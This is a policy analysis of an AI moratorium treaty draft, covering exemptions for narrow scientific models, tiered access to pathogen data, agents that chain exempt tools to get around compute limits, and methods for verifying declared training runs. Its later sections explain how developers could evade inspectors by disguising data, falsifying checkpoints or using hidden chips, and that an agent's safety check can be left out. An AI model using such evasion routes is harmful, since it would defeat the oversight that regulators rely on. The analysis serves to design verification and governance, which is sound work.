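| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect people | Approval of each use |
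| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data. They would bring their code to it and take away only checked results. A model trained on the most hazardous data would stay there. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

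The controls would apply only to new data, leaving out the millions of viral sequences that are already public. This gap matters less if, as Bloomfield and colleagues assume, the most important data are the scarcer measurements of mutations' effects. But they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn dangerous traits that way, the levels will need revision.

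Restricting data would also make it safer to publish models. Retraining a published model on the viral data left out of its training takes little compute, but an attacker can't do it without that data.

A list of functions would also work outside biology. It could include, for instance, predicting more transmissible human viruses, designing AI chips, and finding flaws in monitoring equipment. Officials could apply it before training by asking what the model is for and checking its planned data and outputs. The list would be difficult to word, because broad labels would catch harmless tools and precise ones may miss new dangerous functions.

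Finally, officials could test each model for hazards before its release. The 2023 order moved towards this by asking for test results on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the US security non-profit NTI, recommends that developers assess a tool's risks while building it and then match access to the level of risk. Restricting access is especially important for biological models because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains, they cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

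### Three systems under the four rules

The table assumes a compute limit of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, and a list of functions that includes designing AI chips and writing viral genomes.

| System | Compute limit | Data levels | List of functions | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold-style structure predictor, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Keeps exemption | Keeps exemption | Keeps exemption | Probably keeps exemption |
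| Evo 2, larger version | Loses exemption | Keeps exemption | Depends on the wording | Depends on whether examiners may retrain it |
| Chip-design tool | Not covered | Not covered | Loses exemption | Loses exemption, perhaps too late |

The rules give the same result for the structure predictor, although a much larger successor could exceed the compute limit. Its developers would face only the mild controls of level 1 if they wanted newly measured structures of proteins from human viruses.

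The rules conflict most over Evo 2. It is far above the compute limit, but its developers excluded from its training data the viruses that the data levels are meant to control. Whether the list of functions covers it depends on how the list is worded. Biologists have used Evo models to write the genomes of working phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, so a ban on designing "viruses" would include Evo 2, but a ban on designing "human viruses" might not. The published model would probably pass a hazard test, but it could fail if examiners first retrained it on human viruses.

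The rules were written for biology, and the first two don't apply to the chip-design tool at all. A hazard test could measure how much the tool improves a sample AI chip, but the tool can do harm before it is released. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the company's data centres had already been using its scheduling method for more than a year. For tools of this kind, a test before first use would make more sense than a test before release.

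### Would controls hurt vaccine and drug research?

Vaccine developers need to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and the strictest levels would restrict that kind of data. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the data-level proposal asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Laboratories around the world needed the new virus's data immediately, and few could have waited for a committee to approve access.

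Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection, but someone would first have to declare the outbreak significant, and speed matters most in the earliest days. The exception also would not help researchers preparing for the next pandemic, who would be studying relatives of the virus before it had infected anyone.

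The more general reply is that access can be tiered. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the data where downloads are anonymous. Jaime Yassif of NTI also rejects an all-or-nothing approach, but says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data alone would be enough. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), in *Science*, proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reviewing the restrictions.

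Tiered access is a good answer in principle, but much of what it requires does not exist yet. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions an AI model should refuse, also recommends wider access for verified scientists. It notes that nobody has systematically set up such verification for AI biosecurity, though related fields have it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the committees already controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal.

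Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would have clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a route of appeal. The rules would bind companies as well as universities, and public money would help small laboratories use the secure computers. If governments imposed the restrictions without paying for these measures, the vaccine researchers' objection would be right.

The scheme would affect drug research on ordinary diseases much less, because most biological data would stay at level 0. Extending it to chemistry would affect that research more, since toxicity data are part of everyday drug development.

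### A rule for withdrawal

A treaty could combine control of pathogen data with a short list of functions:

A model loses its exemption if its developer trains it on pathogen data from level 3 or 4 outside an approved research environment. It also loses its exemption if its main outputs are designs for AI chips, methods for making them, methods for training general-purpose models, or ways to defeat the treaty's monitoring.

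The structure predictor and Evo 2 would keep their exemptions. A vaccine model trained on the most sensitive data could keep its exemption too, provided it stayed in the secure environment. Small models need no exemption, so the safeguard for them would have to be the controls on access to the data.

The second condition would apply even on the narrower view of a moratorium's purpose. It need not stop people from designing phone chips, because AI chips are recognisable by their large, fast memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication. However, a tool that can design one kind of chip may be able to design the other, so officials would sometimes have to restrict what a tool is used for instead of the tool itself. The rule would also hinder science, because it would delay efficient chips that could run weather models and protein predictors as well as chatbots.

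## Can general AI agents combine exempt models to get around a moratorium?

The MIRI draft would leave existing general-purpose models in use and let scientists train many specialised ones, and its limits on training wouldn't stop anyone from connecting the two. An agent is a general-purpose model set up to plan and act over many steps, including by running other software. A protein structure predictor can't decide which protein is worth studying, but an agent can, and it can then run the predictor to find out how that protein folds, even if its language model is poor at this. Regulators who assess each model separately under a treaty could overlook what the models can do together.

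### How an agent uses a specialised model

ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that Bran, Cox and colleagues describe in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), works in a way that is now common:

1. The developers give a language model a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the kind of input it needs.
2. The user sets a task. The model writes out what it should do next, names a tool and writes the input.
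3. The model stops writing while an ordinary program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result to the model's text, and the model uses it to revise the plan.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

An agent that combines exempt models doesn't change any model's weights, so it is doing inference (running trained models) and uses no training compute. The MIRI draft does not cap inference. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, because it doesn't change a model's parameters. One of their ideas for policing chips is to connect them with slow cables, which would allow inference but not training. This would barely hinder an agent, because it exchanges short messages with its tools.

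The draft covers combined systems in principle. Article I bans superintelligence built "by any means", and the definition of AI includes any computational system that can plan and act. A combination that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity would therefore be illegal even if nobody had trained anything new. But inspectors would have no compute total to detect it by, and the draft presumes bad intent only when someone breaks the limits on training.

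### What agents have done with tools

An early system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, write code and operate a laboratory robot. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system carried out two standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules, and that chemical analysis found the expected products. Its first program for the robot used the wrong name for a piece of equipment, but the system corrected the mistake after consulting the manual. Coscientist's tools were mostly ordinary software, so the experiment is better evidence that a language model can run equipment than that it can direct other AI models.

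ChemCrow had 18 tools, some of them specialised AI models. It made an insect repellent and three known catalysts in a robotic laboratory run by IBM. It also trained a small model on existing data and used it to propose a new light-absorbing molecule. When chemists made the molecule, it absorbed light most strongly at 336 nanometres, against a target of 369. Expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports average accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

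The Virtual Lab, from Stanford University and the research institute Biohub, is a clearer case of a general model directing specialised ones. It has several agents with different roles, such as lead scientist, immunologist and critic. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes how researchers asked it for a new basis for a vaccine against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies.

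*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents started from four known nanobodies and built a three-stage process to improve them. The protein model ESM scored possible mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and a program called Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents combined the three scores and picked 92 designs. Bacteria could produce more than 90% of them in soluble form, and two gained the ability to bind to a new variant. Binding to a virus does not prove that a nanobody can neutralise it, so both need further testing.

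Biomni, also from Stanford, covers much more of biology. Its developers had a language model search 2,500 papers for useful tools and databases, then filtered the list by hand, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*. This left 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Given a question, Biomni selects from these, makes a plan, writes and runs code, and revises the plan as results arrive. The *Biomni* preprint reports tests on tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases and finding new uses for existing drugs.

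Biomni scored 74.4% on questions about biological databases, where human experts scored 74.7%, according to Scripps AI Enablement. On questions about sequences it scored 81.9%, against 78.8% for the experts. It answered only nine of 52 very hard questions correctly (17.3%), but this was about four times the score of the language models it was compared with.

Stanford University (2026) says Biomni is "specifically trained in biomedical sciences". But *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes a system that prompts Anthropic's existing model, Claude. The paper mentions no change to Claude's weights. This difference would matter under a moratorium because further training could need approval, while prompting never would.

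*BioDyad* (September 2026) describes a later agent that searches Biomni's tools and data for ideas while it develops solutions to biomedical machine-learning problems. All three versions of the agent beat the best listed score of 0.666 on the BioXArena benchmark. The competing agents used the language models their developers had reported using, so some of the gain may come from a better language model.

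People did more in these projects than the word "autonomous" suggests.

| System | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Looked up reactions, calculated volumes, wrote and corrected the robot's program | Moved plates by hand, and gave a hint in a separate test on identifying colours |
| ChemCrow | Chose molecules, planned their synthesis, corrected steps that the robot rejected | Built the tools, set the tasks, made and measured the light-absorbing molecule |
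| Virtual Lab | Chose nanobodies, designed the process, ranked the candidates | Set the problem, supplied tools, fixed errors, made and tested the designs |
| Biomni | Chose tools for each question, planned, wrote and ran code | Filtered the list of tools |

Kim and colleagues report that people wrote about 1% of the Virtual Lab's text, but that figure understates the human contribution. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, it is unclear how many of the agents' words were useful. People also had to correct software errors and prompt the agents between the three stages.

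### Do agents let non-experts use specialist tools?

Bran and colleagues say that ChemCrow lowers the barrier for non-experts. This is plausible, because a user can type a request in plain English instead of learning 18 programs. But expert chemists judged ChemCrow's answers, so their scores don't show whether a beginner could have acted on those answers.

Bran and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers. It rated GPT-4's higher because they were fluent and looked complete, even though they contained factual errors that the chemists caught. This is a reason for doubt, since a beginner could easily make the same mistake. A better test would give beginners a harmless task and the same tools, give half of them an agent as well, and count how many in each group succeeded.

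Agents also make mistakes with specialist tools. *BioTool* (2026) explains that general models often struggle in biomedicine because few such tools appear in their training data, and because scientific databases accept only strictly formatted requests. Developers can reduce these errors by fine-tuning a model on examples of correct requests. This would usually take far less compute than the MIRI draft allows for further training, so existing agents could still get better at using these tools during a moratorium.

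For dangerous biology, a beginner would still need someone to make and test the design. Robotic laboratories could do some of that work, as Coscientist and ChemCrow show, but the company running the laboratory can refuse an order. Bran and colleagues note that human operators and chemists closely supervise automated chemistry platforms. So the claim about non-experts is probably true for computer work but much less certain for laboratory work.

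### Does the combination add new scientific ability?

The Virtual Lab did something neither a language model nor ESM could have done alone, but a moratorium's drafters should care more about how it compares with a team of experts using the same tools. Bran and colleagues concede that anyone with access to ChemCrow's tools could use them individually, "with likely the same result". The Virtual Lab's approach was also fairly conventional. Kim and colleagues say that improving known nanobodies was consistent with earlier work by human teams. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, called the process "quite creative" but also "very reasonable", according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

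The agents mainly saved time, finishing in days work that normally takes months. That helps against a fast-changing virus, but laboratory tests still limit how quickly biologists can learn whether a design works.

Other reviewers are cautious about this approach. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* finds that most studies of language models in catalysis are proofs of concept, with constrained tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* calls pairing a general planner with specialist tools a "design hypothesis" that researchers should test against specialised systems.

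The case for new ability is stronger when software can check answers in seconds, as with AlphaEvolve's improvements to matrix multiplication and AI training. These results matter more to a moratorium than the nanobodies do, because better algorithms could weaken its compute limits.

### Can narrow parts add up to a general intelligence?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI might reach general and even superhuman ability as a large collection of services. Each service would do a bounded task, and nobody would need to build a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. The collection would include services that develop new services, so it could expand to tasks its makers hadn't planned for.

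He presented this as a safer path than building one superintelligent agent. But under a moratorium, it could get around the rules, because each part might be exempt. Critics reply that a single agent would often outperform a collection of services, since it can apply what it learns in one task to another. If they are right, people would still have a reason to build prohibited general models. The collection might also be dangerous itself if it were coordinated well enough to pursue a goal as one agent would.

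ChemCrow, the Virtual Lab and Biomni each rely on a general language model to direct the work, so they don't show that combining narrow systems produces a general one. Without GPT-4, ChemCrow is a set of 18 programs that someone would have to run. Adding more chemistry tools would make ChemCrow better at chemistry but not at law.

Adding up the component models' training compute is also misleading. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train 1,000 specialised models with just under 10^22 FLOP each without asking for approval. The total would be almost 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the Strict Threshold. But separate models don't share what they have learned, so together they are not equivalent to one model trained with that much compute. If the developer joined them into a single network and trained it further, that would be a training run, and the treaty should count the earlier compute towards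 it.

The best reason to take the claim seriously is Drexler's idea of services that develop new services. ChemCrow trained a small model when its task called for one, and *BioDyad* describes an agent whose main job is developing machine-learning solutions. A more capable agent could train a new specialised model for each problem it met, keeping every training run below the level that needs approval. Whether this amounted to general intelligence would depend largely on how well the agent could already recognise and divide up unfamiliar problems.

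The draft is unclear about research that would improve such an agent. Article VIII's list of restricted research covers training methods and AI chips, but not methods for running a trained model (inference). Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban must also cover advances in inference algorithms. That would include a better planning loop, which the article's text does not clearly cover. Drafters could fix this by adding inference methods to the list, but a laboratory that improved an agent for drug discovery might then need to show that its method was useful only for drugs.

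### Training a general model on specialists' outputs

A developer could train a general model to imitate a specialised model instead of calling it. The developer would run the specialised model many times, record its inputs and outputs as text, and fine-tune the general model on them.

Suppose each training example is 400 tokens long and contains a protein sequence, one mutation and the specialised model's score for that mutation. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could use 10^22 FLOP without approval, enough to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens, or 60 million examples. The 10^23 FLOP limit for older models would allow 600 million examples.

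Training a general model on a protein model's scores for mutations could teach it a lot about proteins. It would probably do less for its general ability, because the scores contain little about anything else. The general model may also learn the scores imperfectly, and it would need retraining whenever the protein model improved. Calling the protein model as a tool avoids both problems. Outputs from theorem provers or code-writing programs are more worrying, because they could teach a general model to reason.

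Counting the specialised model's compute towards the general model's total would achieve little here. Adding AlphaFold's 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to a run near the Strict Threshold would raise the total by only 1.5%. The withdrawn US rule on model weights took this approach for some synthetic data.

The MIRI draft has better controls for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers must disclose all their training data, and Scher and colleagues count data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. The treaty's technical body could therefore refuse to approve training on the outputs of theorem provers while allowing training on protein scores. For smaller runs, it would have to accept the risk. The American bill is stricter because it would forbid any fine-tuning of covered systems during its pause, but that ban would not stop anyone from giving a model new tools.

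### Four possible remedies

**Classing the combined system as one model** would address the problem most directly, but it would also do the most damage to science. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If connecting a tool to one of them created a new model, the combination would already be over the limit. A biologist who linked a chatbot to a structure predictor would need an exemption, and approving combinations one by one would be impractical. Biomni's 150 tools can form 11,175 pairs, not counting larger groups. It makes more sense to apply this rule only to parts that a developer trains together.

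**A moratorium could restrict which agents may call listed tools.** The list could cover tools that perform the hazardous functions suggested as grounds for withdrawing exemptions, such as designing AI chips or predicting more transmissible viruses. Companies that provide agents could block calls to those tools, and Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor use of their models for signs of weapons work. Most scientists would be unaffected, but vaccine researchers and chip engineers would lose some automation. People could easily evade the restriction by downloading both the agent and the tool, or by copying text between them by hand.

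The owner of a hazardous tool could restrict access by running it on a secure server, verifying users and recording their requests. These controls would apply whether a person or an agent sent the request. This is safer than relying on the agent to refuse. ChemCrow stops when it finds that a proposed molecule is a controlled chemical, but anyone who built a different agent around the same tools could leave out that check.

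Verification would slow down legitimate users, especially at small laboratories. A limit on the number of requests could also stop a project like the Virtual Lab, which has to score many mutations to find a few good ones. Approving a whole project at once would reduce these problems. None of these measures would cover tools that people have already downloaded.

One option is to accept the gap. No new general training occurs when an agent calls a tool, so a treaty aimed only at more capable general models could leave the practice alone. This would not restrict ordinary science. Scher and colleagues largely take this approach, and say that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. Accepting the gap is safe only while no existing system could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, so its safety depends on when the moratorium starts. A halt in 2023 would have limited agents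 to GPT-4 as their planner, but the available planners improve with each year of delay.

Accepting the gap seems right for most scientific tools, because their benefits have been demonstrated and the evidence of new dangers is thin. For the few tools on the hazardous list, conditions on access are worth the burden. Agents that improve AI itself need the research restrictions in Article VIII, because their most important tools are ordinary compilers and chips, which no treaty could put behind access controls.

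Each year, officials could check whether that division still held by giving the best permitted agent a set of AI research tasks, with and without the newest exempt models. If the exempt models made a large difference, they would belong on the list. Human experts should grade the results, because fluent wrong answers easily misled ChemCrow's automated grader.

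## How could inspectors check a training run declared as narrow?

Under any wording of a treaty's exemptions, officials have to rely on what a developer tells them about a training run. To check a run declared as narrow, inspectors would need to establish whether the declared data is narrow, whether the developer trained on that data, and whether people will use the model as declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why the first two need separate checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. A developer can break the rules by making a false declaration, or by honestly declaring forbidden data and hoping that nobody notices.

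For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft would require officials to see the code, the data and a compute estimate, and to approve the run in writing before it starts. Article IV also lets them refuse a run if they get too little access to the data. The inspectors who approve runs come from both the United States and China, must be physically present, and can each withhold approval. During training, the developer must hand over checkpoints on request and may make only changes that officials approved in advance. Officials can pause the run if they see worrying abilities or behaviour.

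These powers apply whether or not the model is narrow. But they would matter most for a narrow model that needed an exemption to exceed 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors would have to confirm that it qualified. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a successor to Evo 2 on the same amount of data, 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

### Is the declared data narrow?

Nobody can read 9.3 trillion letters, but inspectors can draw records at random and examine those:

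chance of finding forbidden data = 1 − (1 − forbidden share)^(number of draws)

If 1% of the data is forbidden, an inspector who checks 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding some of it. If the share is 0.01%, the inspector needs about 30,000 records for the same chance. These numbers barely depend on the size of the data set. At a minute per record, 300 records would take one person five hours, and 30,000 would take 500 hours. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to false records in a data centre's logs, and calculate that 3,200 draws would detect a share of 0.1% with 96% probability.

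The number of records inspectors need to draw depends on how much forbidden data a treaty allows. Under a cap of 10^22 FLOP on training with text, a developer could train a model of Evo 2's size on about 42 billion tokens of text, or 0.45% of this data set. If inspectors drew 660 records and found no text, they could be 95% confident that the developer was under the cap.

If a rule allows a larger share, inspectors have to estimate the actual share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up to the MIRI draft by its lead author, gives the example of a rule that at most 5% of the training data may be computer code. Inspectors would need about 1,800 draws to measure a share of that size to within one percentage point.

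This arithmetic makes several assumptions:

- **Inspectors choose the records.** They need a complete list of the data and a source of random numbers that the developer can't predict.
- **Longer files are more likely to come up.** If a few very long files hold 1% of the data, inspectors who draw files with equal probability will probably miss them.
- **Repeats count.** A file that makes up 0.01% of an archive accounts for about 1% of the training if the model sees it 100 times and everything else once. Inspectors should therefore sample the sequence that the model will process, not the archive.
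- **Inspectors recognise forbidden data when they see it.** If they recognise it only half the time, they need twice as many draws. If the developer has disguised it perfectly, no number of draws will help.

Software can help inspectors recognize the data, and can scan all of it instead of a sample. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether symbols occur with the expected frequencies, and whether an existing model predicts the data about as well as it predicts genuine examples. English encoded in DNA letters would probably fail both tests if the encoding were simple, because the sequences for a few common characters, such as the space, would recur far more often than any pattern in a real genome.

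Inspectors can also trace records to their source, which suits weather and genome models because their data come largely from public archives. An archive could itself contain planted material, so Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only data sets old enough that exploiting them would be impractically slow. A weather model could be trained under this rule fairly easily, since it would lose only the most recent few years of data, but a vaccine model might lose the data it needs most.

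### Did the developer train on that data?

A developer could show inspectors an archive of genomes and then train on something else. To make this harder, inspectors can require a data commitment, which is a fingerprint of the data that the developer hands over before training. A program called a hash function produces the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Inspectors can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the data has not changed.

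The fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer used the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. The developer supplies the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other.

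Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a computer generates both from a number called a seed. As part of their method, Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the fingerprints of all the data. If the developer later swapped in a different data set, the seed would change, and the checkpoints would no longer match the starting weights or data order. This would also help enforce a rule that an exempt model must start from random weights, because inspectors could calculate what those weights should have been.

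Another part relies on memorisation. A model predicts an example that it has just seen slightly better than similar examples that it has never seen:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of a training example peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has seen it. If there is no such peak, the developer may not have trained on the example when they claimed to. When inspectors sample 1% of the data, these new tests add about 1.3% of the compute used in the original run. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the tests would take sixteen H100 chips about 19 days at half their top speed.

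Memorisation tests cannot reveal undeclared data, because inspectors don't know which examples to test for. To detect it, they need to re-run parts of the training.

### Re-running parts of the training

Inspectors can load one checkpoint, train on the data declared for the next segment of the run, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Undeclared data would have produced different weights. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, dividing its training into 18 segments. In one test, they secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, or about 0.3% of the data for the whole run. The weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy.

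This is encouraging because 0.3% is less than the 0.45% of text the cap would allow in the genome model. But Evo 2 is about 300 times larger than GPT-2, and Choi and colleagues warn that their method can miss small additions.

The sampling formula also shows how much compute re-running requires. Suppose inspectors re-run 30 of a run's 1,000 segments, using 3% of the original compute. If the developer falsified 10% of the segments, the inspectors have a 96% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only 1%, the chance falls to about 26%, and raising it to 95% would mean re-running about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run.

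Shorter segments take less compute to check. If the same run had 100,000 segments, re-running 300 would use 0.3% of the compute and have a 95% chance of catching falsification if 1% of segments were falsified. However, saving that many checkpoints of a 40-billion-parameter model would take about 8 petabytes for the weights alone. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, so that inspectors can pick a shorter stretch to check themselves.

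Even an honest re-run rarely gives identical weights, because chips can round numbers or add them up in slightly different ways. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and could re-run the same segment several times to see how much the results normally vary. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) instead removed the variation in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by computing at higher precision and controlling the rounding. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

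The best figures on error rates come from *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which tested a combination of statistical checks and re-running on 2,700 training runs. Some runs were honest, and in others the researchers had tampered with the training, mislabelled the data or fabricated the results. The system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Its F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most dishonest runs and rejects few honest ones, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 out of 1. The statistical checks could not distinguish well-made fabrications from honest runs, so catching those depended on re-running.

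These models had at most 500,000 parameters, compared with Evo 2's 40 billion. The full system also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model. To check a model the size of Evo 2, inspectors would have to carry out a training run above the Strict Threshold themselves. A treaty body should therefore keep the re-running, which took little compute, and drop the reference model.

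If a failed check meant an immediate ban, even a 4.4% error rate would ban about two of every 50 honest laboratories. Baker and colleagues recommend escalating gradually when evidence is ambiguous, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to closer investigation or a temporary pause.

Some scientific models would need different checks. Theorem provers and game-playing systems that learn by trial and error produce much of their data during training, so nobody can fingerprint it in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to such systems. They tested memorisation only on language models, and note that the tests may need adjusting for image models, which often see the same data many times. A treaty body should try these tests on small weather, genome and X-ray models before relying on them.

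### What has anyone built?

Several groups have built parts of such a system. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that records fingerprints and digital signatures during training. The prototype handles models that classify images or make predictions from tables, so a similar tool might suit an X-ray classifier. *OVIG* (2026) sets out a protocol in which a developer commits to a record of the run and a committee then replays randomly chosen parts. The developer gets paid only if every replayed part passes, and a treaty could make an exemption depend on the same condition.

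Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later challenged a fingerprint, the owner would have to produce the matching data. The device is mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests, but it could also help to show whether undeclared training data had come in. It would have to run continuously, because a data set the size of Evo 2's, at one byte per DNA letter, could arrive over a single 100-gigabit connection in about 12 minutes.

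| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints recorded during training | Prototype for image and table models (*AIBoMGen*) |
| Memorisation tests | Tested on language models of up to 1 billion parameters (Choi and colleagues) |
| Re-running segments | Tested on models of up to 124 million parameters (Choi and colleagues) |
| Exact re-running on different chips | Tested on models of up to 117 million parameters (Srivastava and colleagues) |
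| Fingerprinting all data-centre traffic | Design only (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up (Baker and colleagues) |

The technical methods are not yet ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places proof of training at the research and development stage, and Scher says methods for verifying training data need more work before anyone can rely on them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure power use and the like, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect developers to be able to get around the first three until there is substantial progress.

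On-site inspectors could make up for some of this, since they can watch the run as it happens instead of reconstructing it afterwards. But no check on a declared run can reveal a different run on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part, because a rule-breaker will exploit that part.

### Will people use the model as declared?

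Nobody can read a model's purpose from its weights, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack could use the same genome model. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of today's models as effectively opaque. Better tools for understanding them might reveal more of what a model can do, as tests on checkpoints already try to, but would not reveal what a person plans to do with it.

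**Declarations** give inspectors something to compare with later behaviour. A developer could state who will use the model, for what, and on which chips. Scher argues that registering research plans in advance helps to prevent accidental violations and makes excuses harder, and registering a model's purpose should do the same. He also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that their organisation is complying. This is easy to arrange, but he concedes it would not stop a highly competent adversary.

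**Audits** can show whether the declaration still holds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for high-risk AI organisations. An auditor at a company with an exempt X-ray model could compare the company's chip use with the number of scans hospitals send it. If the chips did far more work than the scans required, the auditor could ask what else they were being used for. Keeping records for inspectors to request would be less intrusive but provide weaker evidence.

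**Whistleblowers** can report what the records leave out, including a purpose that managers have discussed only in private. Scher takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If 20 employees knew about a false declaration and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 88%. With five employees, it would be 41%. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. Whistleblowers are likely to be more useful against companies than against states, because a government running a secret project could choose staff it trusted or threaten their families.

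These measures work best while the weights stay with the declared user. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can audit every copy. A treaty should therefore let a developer publish an exempt model only if it would be acceptable in anyone's hands. A weather model trained only on weather data would probably qualify, but a model whose exemption depended on a promise about its use would not.

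### Patient records, drug data and defence imagery

The best way to check that training data is narrow is to examine it, but its owner may have good reasons to keep it private. The MIRI draft requires officials to log access to sensitive data and protect it against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away. Scher and colleagues say these rules should protect health information, trade secrets and classified data, among other things. But inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run, and the technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments. A European hospital or drug company might reasonably find that hard to accept.

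Random sampling protects patients' privacy to some extent. To look for forbidden data that makes up 1% of the records, inspectors need to see only 300 scans, even if the hospital has 10 million. Hospitals could remove names first, and inspectors need only confirm that each record is a scan with a permitted label. Looking for a smaller share would expose more scans, though, and a share of 0.01% would require 30,000.

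Drug companies have a different worry, which is that a rival could learn a lot from even a few hundred records if they showed which compounds the company was testing and which had failed. It would be safer to have software check the data and report only whether it passes. Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, so they also propose small "trusted clusters", computers that both sides can inspect and guard, and that would release little more than the result of the check.

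Defence imagery is the hardest case. Satellite pictures can reveal what a country is watching and how clearly it can see, so few armed forces would show even 300 of them to a rival's inspectors. A trusted cluster might eventually solve this, but governments would have to trust it with some of their most closely guarded secrets.

Until then, a treaty could either take a government's word for what its secret data contains or refuse to exempt the run. Refusal is the better choice, because a government could otherwise easily hide a general-purpose model by keeping its training data secret. Armed forces could still train image classifiers below 10^22 FLOP without showing anyone the data. Governments may demand an exception for larger military runs before they sign.
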